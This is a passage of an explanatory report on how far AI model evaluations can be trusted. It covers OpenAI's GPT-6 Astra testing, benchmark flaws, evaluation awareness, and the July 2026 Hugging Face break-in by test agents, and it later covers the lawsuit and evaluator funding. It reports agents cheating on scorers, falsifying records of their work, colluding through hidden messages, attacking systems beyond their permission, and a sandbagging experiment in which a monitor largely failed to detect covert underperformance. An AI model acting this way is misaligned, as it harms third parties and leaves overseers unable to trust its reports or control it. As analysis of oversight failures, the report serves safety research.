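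In November, OpenAI also rated a more specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only vetted customers can use it. So in practice, a Critical score has determined who may use a model and under what controls, rather than whether OpenAI sells it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28 it said it had shelved the release because the model had done badly in tests of alignment, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized task and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

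GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor in some ways. It was less likely to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. But it did worse on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original press report did not identify them.

This decision shows that a bad score can stop the release of a valuable product. But it did not depend on a capability threshold, and outsiders do not know what score would have been good enough. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card for a later release, GPT-6.2 Astra. That model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1.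 The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, but without comparable scores for both models, outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved or OpenAI changed its standard.

### Who can move a threshold

A developer can also change the written rules. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is defensible because a pause by one company might only let a less careful one get ahead, but it removes the pledge in close races, where it was most valuable.

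Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that in August OpenAI was rewriting its own framework while still deciding whether Astra had reached the Critical level. Similarly, a rating trigger would be little threat to a borrower that could rewrite its loan contract during a downgrade.

Some changes are necessary because tests become uninformative as models improve. For this reason, OpenAI retired two tests it had used to assess High cyber capability. It also replaced two of its three tests for Critical biological capability. If a developer could never revise its tests, its thresholds would soon depend on questions that every new model could answer.

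InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for common standards that would require developers to prove their safeguards before a model passes a set level of ability. Shared thresholds would make it harder for one company to lower its standards alone. Altman and Brockman would base the threshold largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better.

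Developers can measure perplexity on any text, which is an advantage. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from letting a model reason step by step. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal software, so outsiders cannot verify them. A common threshold would therefore need a common test run by someone outside the companies.

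### Leaked answers and faulty questions

The harm from a wrong score depends on the direction of the error. If a model's hacking score is too high, the developer may add safeguards the model does not need, and customers may overpay for it or trust it with work it cannot do. If the hacking score is too low, or a test makes the model look better behaved than it is, the developer may release a dangerous model with too little protection.

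Leaked answers usually push scores up. OpenAI gives an example from ExploitBench, in which Astra received a description of one flaw and failed to build an attack with it. Astra then used a different published flaw it remembered in the same software, and got full marks without doing the assigned task. The result overstates how well Astra can work from an unfamiliar flaw, but it did not mislead OpenAI much, because Astra also did well on flaws that became public after its training data ended.

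Test software can also reveal information that the model is not supposed to have. In one biology test, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and OpenAI did not tell it that only one would. Some unfinished versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test software that included "single_true". Astra still scored 0%. Picking one candidate at random would be right about 20% of the time, so the zero is hard to interpret as a measure of biological knowledge. OpenAI has retired the test.

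Benchmark scores can be too low or too high. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers long used to advertise their models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, which can lower a model's score. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, which can raise their scores if they remember the expected answers.

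These errors would partly cancel out in a model's total, but that would not make the total trustworthy. Suppose faulty marking lowers a model's score by 10 points and leaked answers raise it by 10. The score is right by accident, and fixing only the marking would make it 10 points too high. Once most models have high scores, the differences between them may depend more on which answers each has seen than on how well each can program.

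### The software around the model

A model needs software, called a harness, to carry out a long task. The harness gives the model tools, passes on the results, and controls which earlier steps the model can still see. The same model can do much better with a better harness.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured 62.7% with the standard harness it uses to compare models from different developers. On the same day, it measured 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

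Both figures can be correct. The 62.7% figure is the right one for choosing between two companies' models, because that comparison holds the harness constant. A customer who will use OpenAI's harness may learn more from 99.9%. For a dangerous ability, the higher figure is usually the relevant one, because a criminal can also look for the best harness. An evaluator who tested hacking only with a standard harness could badly underestimate what a skilled attacker could do with the same model.

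A score also depends on how points are awarded. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to doctors' questions, longer answers tend to score better because they are more likely to mention items on the marking list. OpenAI therefore subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the adjustment lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. The older GPT-5.5 wrote longer answers, and its score fell from 57.2 to 51.8.

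OpenAI corrected Astra's health results on September 22, nineteen days after the release, because it had set up the tests wrongly. A hospital group that decided in the first two weeks would have relied on the wrong figures and had no way of noticing.

Customers may also get a different system from the one that was tested. OpenAI's published results on recent V8 flaws are for Astra with special access for security work, not the ordinary version. A customer who relied on them would overestimate how much the ordinary version could help with security testing, but a regulator worried about stolen or misused access would want those results.

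### Cheating on the test

A model can also get points by cheating, for example by finding the answer in the test software. The evaluator has to decide how to count these attempts. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 35, and cheats on 25. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 65% if it counts as success, and 53% if the evaluator excludes those attempts.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating, and it did not consider them robust. Depending on which estimate they saw, a reader could conclude that the model can handle a long day's work or several weeks' work.

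The lowest reading of a score is the safest guide for a customer who wants honest work, but it may be a poor guide to danger. A model that breaks into the scoring system has demonstrated that ability, even though it has not shown that it can do the assigned task.

OpenAI built a test for unauthorized attacks after a July incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. It took the hardest problems from that evaluation, ExploitGym, and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards in customers' versions, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of its runs.

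This is a large improvement, and OpenAI says it did not train Astra on copies of the test. But the test covers only two planted systems and one kind of task. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to make clearer that a lack of observed failures does not show a model is reliable in other settings.

### Abilities that a test fails to draw out

A test shows what a model did, which may be less than it can do. Evaluators call the work of getting a model's best performance "elicitation", and weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look safer than it is.

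Refusals are the simplest cause. In the test of hands-on biological knowledge, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, or 63.3%, well below the 80% threshold. But it refused or only partly answered about 16 others because OpenAI had trained it to avoid dangerous topics. If OpenAI counts all of those as correct, the score rises to 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, leaves refusals out when it scores its own tests. Under that method, Astra gets 38 out of 44, or 86%. Either correction puts Astra above the threshold, so the choice between them does not affect the decision, but ignoring refusals would have wrongly put it below.

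Developers can also test a version of the model that they have trained not to refuse, as OpenAI did for the Critical biology tests. That version did not always score higher. On the protein test, it scored 0.35, compared with 0.40 for the ordinary version, and OpenAI sensibly reported the higher figure.

Results also depend on how long the evaluator has to test. Astra needed 29 hours for its first successful attack on the browser, so an evaluator who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Outside evaluators often have to stop early. NPR reported that SecureBio got four business days with Astra, although an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard for evaluators. A short test can still prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but when it finds nothing, the evaluator may have run out of time.

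OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound because better prompts, extra training, longer attempts or different software could all reveal more capability. This makes a result just below a threshold hard to use. If a model scores 78% against a threshold of 80%, and more effort could easily add five points, the developer has little reason to treat the model as below the threshold.

A model could also hide its ability on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. To test whether Astra could do this, OpenAI told it to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous subjects, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then told Astra to avoid detection and had another AI model read its written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. This monitor flagged fewer than 11% of the questions on which Astra had underperformed, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

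Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result is not evidence that it underperformed in the real tests, but it does weaken one way of ruling that out. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging if the model tried it.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters most for tests of behaviour. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test, but misbehaves in 2% of tasks otherwise. If it detects a test in half of the evaluator's runs, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be 1%. If the next version detects a test in 95% of runs, the measured rate drops to 0.1%. The developer sees a tenfold improvement, although the model's behaviour with customers hasn't changed.

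Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found signs of this awareness in Astra's written reasoning. At a high reasoning setting, 41.1% of Astra's runs included a mention that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo also found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

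OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its own employees had given to earlier models. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap too large to be luck. Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Among tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

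That is a good check, but it can remove only the runs in which a model wrote down its suspicion that it was being tested. Astra tends to write less of its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and it can do more without writing it down. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with less than four for GPT-5.6 Sol, though leaked problems may have inflated the estimate. Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes when told to. As models improve in these ways, a low rate of written suspicion becomes weaker evidence that they have not recognized the test.

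Transformer, a publication about AI, uses the system card to raise the possibility that Astra behaved well in order to pass. The evidence does not establish this, because a model can notice a test and still behave as it would have anyway. Many of Astra's remarks in the planted-answer test were also about whether the problem was deliberately impossible. Still, OpenAI says people can treat an evaluation in which a model reasons about how it will be graded much like one whose questions the model saw in training.

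A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look worse than it is. The AI Security Institute put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated outside targets, in some cases by inventing false identities to get malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and it sometimes noticed real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it correctly believed that nobody could get hurt, the test exaggerates the danger.

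The institute is cautious about that excuse because models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their limits. If a model misbehaves only when it believes a system is fake, it is safe only if that belief is usually correct.

The problem persists in later models. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card that thezvi quotes. GPT-6 Cyber crossed the boundaries in less than 1% of planted-answer test runs, compared with about 5% for its predecessor. But The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI still worries that models may recognize tests and change their behaviour. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody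 is watching.

### What flawed tests can still do

Some critics object to inferring alignment from scores at all. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* dismisses OpenAI's comparison because OpenAI counts flags on everyday tasks and then makes a general claim about the model's character. This is a fair objection to the word "aligned", but it is less persuasive against the narrower claim that Astra oversteps less often on ordinary coding work, which is useful to anyone who buys it for coding.

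Flawed tests can still rank models correctly. A marking error that lowers every model's score by five points does not change their order. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on old vulnerabilities, on recent ones and on Irregular's challenges. These tests do not share all the same weaknesses, so a developer can be fairly confident that Astra is the better hacker even if every percentage is wrong. For the same reason, credit ratings could rank companies well even when the default rate for each letter grade changed from year to year.

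Rankings are less reliable when an error affects one model more than another. Evaluation awareness causes this kind of error because the newer model usually has more of it. A comparison of Astra's behaviour with GPT-5.6 Sol's may therefore favour Astra by an unknown amount.

The strongest evidence for testing is that it stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. A bad result can be much more informative than a good one. Suppose 30% of new models are unsafe, and a test fails half of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones. A model that fails has an 81% chance of being unsafe, while one that passes still has an 18% chance, which is down from 30% but hardly reassuring. A developer therefore has good reason to hold back a model that fails the test, but much less reason to trust one that passes.

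Good results can still support limited conclusions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to serve a long-term goal of their own. That conclusion has to be tested again as models change.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that even an accurate assessment can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing models and the software around them, and people find new uses for them. They also argue that testing a model alone misses risks that come from how a company uses and protects it. On September 29, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots" to Astra's system card. The new product runs Astra as an always-on agent, and results from tests with a clear end may not apply to an agent that runs continuously.

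## What tested AI systems did outside the tests

In 2026, AI models broke into several organizations' computer systems while taking tests of their hacking ability. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model can hack has to let it try, which is safe only if the test environment is isolated. In these cases the isolation failed, and the tests themselves caused damage. Credit ratings don't carry this risk, because an analyst can study a shaky borrower without harming anyone.

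### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. Between July 11 and 13, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into parts of its systems. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a long task on its own.) According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent attacks a piece of software through a given flaw and retrieves a hidden text called a flag to prove the attack worked. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous requests from customers, to measure everything the models could do. It relied on the test environment to keep the agents off the internet.

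Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. Only a few OpenAI staff used this model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use in a version with more safeguards, played a smaller part.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, in which agents ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories.

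Outsiders had no system card for the research model, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company's first statement had called the model "pre-release", which made it sound like a future product. Outsiders had some warning about GPT-5.6 Sol, because estimates of its time horizon depended heavily on how evaluators counted its cheating. A careful reader could have learned that the model cheated a lot, but not that it might attack another company to cheat.

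### Why the agents attacked

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some of them were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved exercise was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercises. But they had read a description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each flag. METR's investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions.

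Either way, the attack was pointless. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the agents' methods, so an agent could have passed by submitting a flag it had worked out by cheating. This is also a flaw in the score, because a model could have received credit for an exercise that nobody can do.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their work. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 7% contained at least one falsely recorded command. The falsifications it found were small trials, but it could not rule out others. An evaluator who grades a model by reading such a record could give it a good score for work it never did.

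Some agents refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." But among the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. An agent's behavior depended heavily on whether it had found the others, so testing each agent alone would have missed most of the danger. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford University, told NPR that results vary more when evaluators test a group of models rather than a single one.

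### The warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before July 11, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left notes for one another and reached the internet during training | One team noticed some of this, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know |
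| June 26–27 | Gained administrator control of the server that supplied their software | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took the server offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted hacking tests |
| July 8–13 | Found new ways to communicate and get online, then attacked Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
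| July 19–20 | Gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems | Traced an alert to the agents, stopped the test and contacted Hugging Face |

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the incident, so the estimate benefits from hindsight. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff who investigated the June 27 alert let the test continue.

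The versions that customers use might have behaved much better. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software from its products could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems. That might still not be enough for a very large group of agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack without these protections, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number of attackers from 1,000 to 10. In July, a single agent found 14 working sets of Hugging Face credentials and posted them for all the others.

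OpenAI did not release the research model based on a good score, so this was not a case of customers trusting a misleading score. ExploitGym measures whether a model can attack the software it is assigned, and was not designed to measure what the model does when it gets stuck.

OpenAI says it had tested and validated the test environment, but that assurance failed when the agents combined several flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI's checks may have been adequate for weaker models working alone. Like an AAA rating based on years of rising house prices, they gave too little protection once conditions changed.

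### Whether tests of the finished model could have caught it

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and the last one is the finished model. Apollo Research's essay *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, published before the break-in, argues that outsiders should examine the earlier checkpoints too. The essay is mainly about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a harmful goal of its own. A scheming model can escape detection only if it hides its behaviour well and its reasoning is hard to read. Even if both are true of the finished model, an earlier checkpoint may still reveal the scheming.

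After the break-in, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argued that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). His argument implies that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident.

The record supports this claim in one important way, because a rule that requires tests before release would not have covered a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Even if OpenAI had tested the model as carefully as it tests a product, the results would have come too late, since the damage happened during a test.

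Signs also appeared during training. OpenAI later found that agents had increasingly probed their environment for shortcuts during one of the training runs behind the research model. Serious cases of unauthorized communication had also become more common. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original broke into where the original was stored and copied it. The agent received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. An outside assessor who examined the training in May or June could have found this kind of evidence.

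But the finished model might not have hidden the problem. The agents stated their plans in their reasoning, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automated scorer, so the break-in was a poor example of the secret scheming that Apollo had in mind. In OpenAI's later planted-answer test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden system in more than half of its runs, so testing a finished model can reveal the same tendency. If OpenAI had run that test in June, in a better-sealed environment, it could have learned what its agents might do.

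Outside testers also evaluated some models before they were finished. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. But these evaluations were done ahead of product releases, so they would probably not have covered a research model either.

Apollo is right that a test tied to release can come too late, or not at all. But the claim is too strong if it means no test of the finished research model could have revealed the danger. OpenAI tested how well that model could hack, but it also needed to test whether the model would stay within its limits.

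Another event in July supports testing more than the version customers will get. On July 19, agents from a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems. This model came from the same family as Astra but had different final training. Astra's clean result in the planted-answer test is not directly comparable with this event, but it did not apply to every related model OpenAI was running.

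The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a schedule that would cover more of these models. Developers would test a model when it surpasses the previous best during training, and again after major changes to the system around it. This would produce earlier warnings, but it would also require more tests of powerful models, each needing a secure environment and a working monitor.

In November, OpenAI agreed to give Apollo access to selected training checkpoints. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. Apollo's findings should be better evidence for or against its argument than the Hugging Face case, because it will be able to compare versions of the same model.

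### Tests with an open internet connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of hacking tests and found three in which its models had reached real systems. In one, a model published malicious software that real computers downloaded and ran. Two of the affected organizations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

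A contractor had accidentally left these agents' environment connected to the internet, so they did not have to break out of it, according to *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). OpenAI disclosed a similar case, in which a model attacked a real website after being told in its instructions that it had no internet access. The exercise used an invented name for its target, which happened to match that of the real site.

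The contractor in OpenAI's case was Irregular, the security firm that also tested Astra. Irregular later said that its customers' disclosures all stemmed from the same problem in one test scenario. In earlier coverage, linked from *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, ITPro also attributed incidents at Meta and Anthropic to Irregular's misconfigurations.

Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. But a model in a properly sealed environment could not have reached a real system, however badly it behaved, so the rate among runs with an open connection is more useful. If there were only 600 of those, for example, the rate would be one in 200. The overall rate may be low more because testers rarely left a connection open than because models behave well when they do.

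In these tests, a high hacking score could still have been correct, because the models showed that they could attack a target, even though it was the wrong one. The score could not measure whether a model would detect that the target was real and stop. OpenAI's model apparently mistook the real target for part of the exercise, so its attack is weak evidence that it was willing to harm anyone, and stronger evidence that a model can do real damage when its testers give it false information.

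The open connection may also have inflated some scores, because a model that can search the internet might find answers there. SC Media's columnist therefore wants testing contracts to require a record of the exact setup for each run. If an evaluator discovered a fault three months later, it could then tell customers which results to discard. Without such records, a customer would have to distrust all the results or hope the fault had not affected them.

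METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents in October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR's findings may show whether the models ignored signs that they were attacking real systems.

Companies disclosed other incidents after the Hugging Face break-in, including the hacking of an Australian government website, so the harm was not confined to technology companies. ITPro mentions this case only briefly and doesn't explain what task the agents had or how the model had scored beforehand, so outsiders can't tell from its report whether a test had misled anyone.

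### What Britain's simulations added

The AI Security Institute used simulated outside targets to study a mistake like Irregular's without endangering anyone. In its September 2026 results, Astra attacked those targets in 12% of runs when internet access seemed to be on by accident. Clearer instructions cut that to 0.4%.

A customer who saw only OpenAI's planted-answer test, in which Astra never attacked the forbidden system, could easily have concluded that Astra always respects such limits. The institute's result is compatible with OpenAI's zero, because the model had no permission to attack the second system in OpenAI's test, while the institute made the limits less clear. People often give unclear instructions, so a company that wants to use Astra as an agent needs both results.

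The thirtyfold difference between the institute's two versions also identifies something a customer can change. A hospital group could state clearly which systems an agent may use, and block access to all the others in case the instruction fails. An average of the two rates, about 6%, would hide the effect of clearer instructions.

Harsher tests still depend on someone thinking of the right conditions. The institute simulated an open internet connection, which evaluators already knew was possible. Before May, few people would have thought to test whether hundreds of isolated agents would organize themselves through a software server.

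### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it. In August it announced a pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on August 28.

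These pauses delayed valuable work, which is good evidence that OpenAI took the incident seriously. But they came late. The company had restarted its hacking tests on July 7, only two days after discovering that agents had taken over one of its servers, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

The rules OpenAI adopted afterwards may matter more than the length of the pauses. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company now requires monitoring of their reasoning during all training and tests that involve tool use. When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

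This rule resembles a rating trigger because a warning leads to action without a long debate. It is safer than many financial triggers because pausing a test does not force anyone to sell anything. If staff had followed such a rule on June 27, they would probably have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in. The rule works only if the monitor detects a severe problem and OpenAI is willing to interrupt expensive work.

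### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. The state alleges that OpenAI misled consumers about its efforts to test models safely and created a public nuisance by endangering public safety. It wants the court to order safer testing and make the company pay for its alleged violations.

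The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The office also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that agents gained unauthorized access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, according to the complaint.

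OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical report, the independent investigation and the company's stronger safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which reports his statement, notes that no court has tested the allegations.

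Pusateri is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. But this does not answer the complaint that OpenAI mishandled its own warnings. OpenAI's technical report is probably the state's best evidence for that complaint, because in it the company admits that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

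The word "entirely" is harder to defend. OpenAI could hardly have predicted that hundreds of agents would cooperate to attack Hugging Face through previously unknown flaws, but it could have predicted a less specific danger. By July 5 it knew that agents taking the same test had seized control of a server they were supposed to use only for installing software.

The figure of 80 incidents is also a poor measure of harm, because an agent that briefly reached a public web page and one that stole private data might each count as one loss of control. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, and accuses the company of obstructing its inquiries.

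Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about such failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. That is not quite true of the July attack, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. The argument fits Anthropic's cases better, since two of the organizations had not noticed the intrusions. Reuters reports that developers often disclosed incidents weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

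In its consumer protection claim, Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments ran under strict controls and constant oversight. The claim does not depend on whether any evaluation score was wrong. A rating agency can defend a rating that proved wrong as an honest opinion about the future, but OpenAI was describing its own current practices. If the case goes to trial, the court can compare those statements with OpenAI's records of what its staff and monitors were doing.

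## Who evaluates AI companies, and on what terms

An outside evaluator sees only what an AI developer agrees to show, whereas a court can order OpenAI to hand over its records. The evaluator may also need the developer's permission to publish. Anyone who relies on the evaluator's report therefore has to ask who paid for it, what the evaluator saw, and what the evaluator had to leave out.

### Who pays the evaluators

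METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, gets most of its funding from donors, including foundations, wealthy individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. But developers let it use their models for free, and it relies on this access for its own research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

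Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, charges for its work. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (Apollo Research, 2025) says that Apollo generally asks for a fair market price, refuses any payment that depends on the result, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was changing from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public mission. It also said that it had raised money from investors and was building tools to monitor AI coding agents (Apollo Research, 2026). It hopes to sell these tools first to companies at the forefront of building or using such agents, so some of its customers may also be companies it evaluates. Apollo would then have an extra reason to keep those companies happy, although finding that a model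 needs closer monitoring could also help it sell its tools.

Other evaluators are businesses. Irregular runs hacking tests for developers, and Faculty, owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is working with Anthropic. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Thezvi relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners care about more than the price, but a firm that a developer might buy is in a different position from one funded by donations.

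Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so the institutes don't depend on AI companies for money, but they still depend on them for access to models. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* describes August 2024 agreements that let the American institute test both companies' models before and after release. These agreements were voluntary, as Britain's arrangements are. When the British institute tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards for almost any request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

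Evaluators have different funders, but all need the developer to give them access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that some evaluators are careful about what they say because they hope the companies will invite them again.

### What evaluators used to accept

Until recently, developers offered outside evaluators fairly restrictive terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators often got limited access to a model, little information about it and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access but does not explain what that means.

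Developers also had a say in what evaluators published. When METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. The post still said that METR had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. OpenAI evidently did not suppress every unwelcome finding, but readers cannot tell whether it had anything removed.

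METR got better terms in a pilot earlier that year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. It wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make these operations hard to shut down. The finding was unwelcome to all four companies, and none had a right to approve the report.

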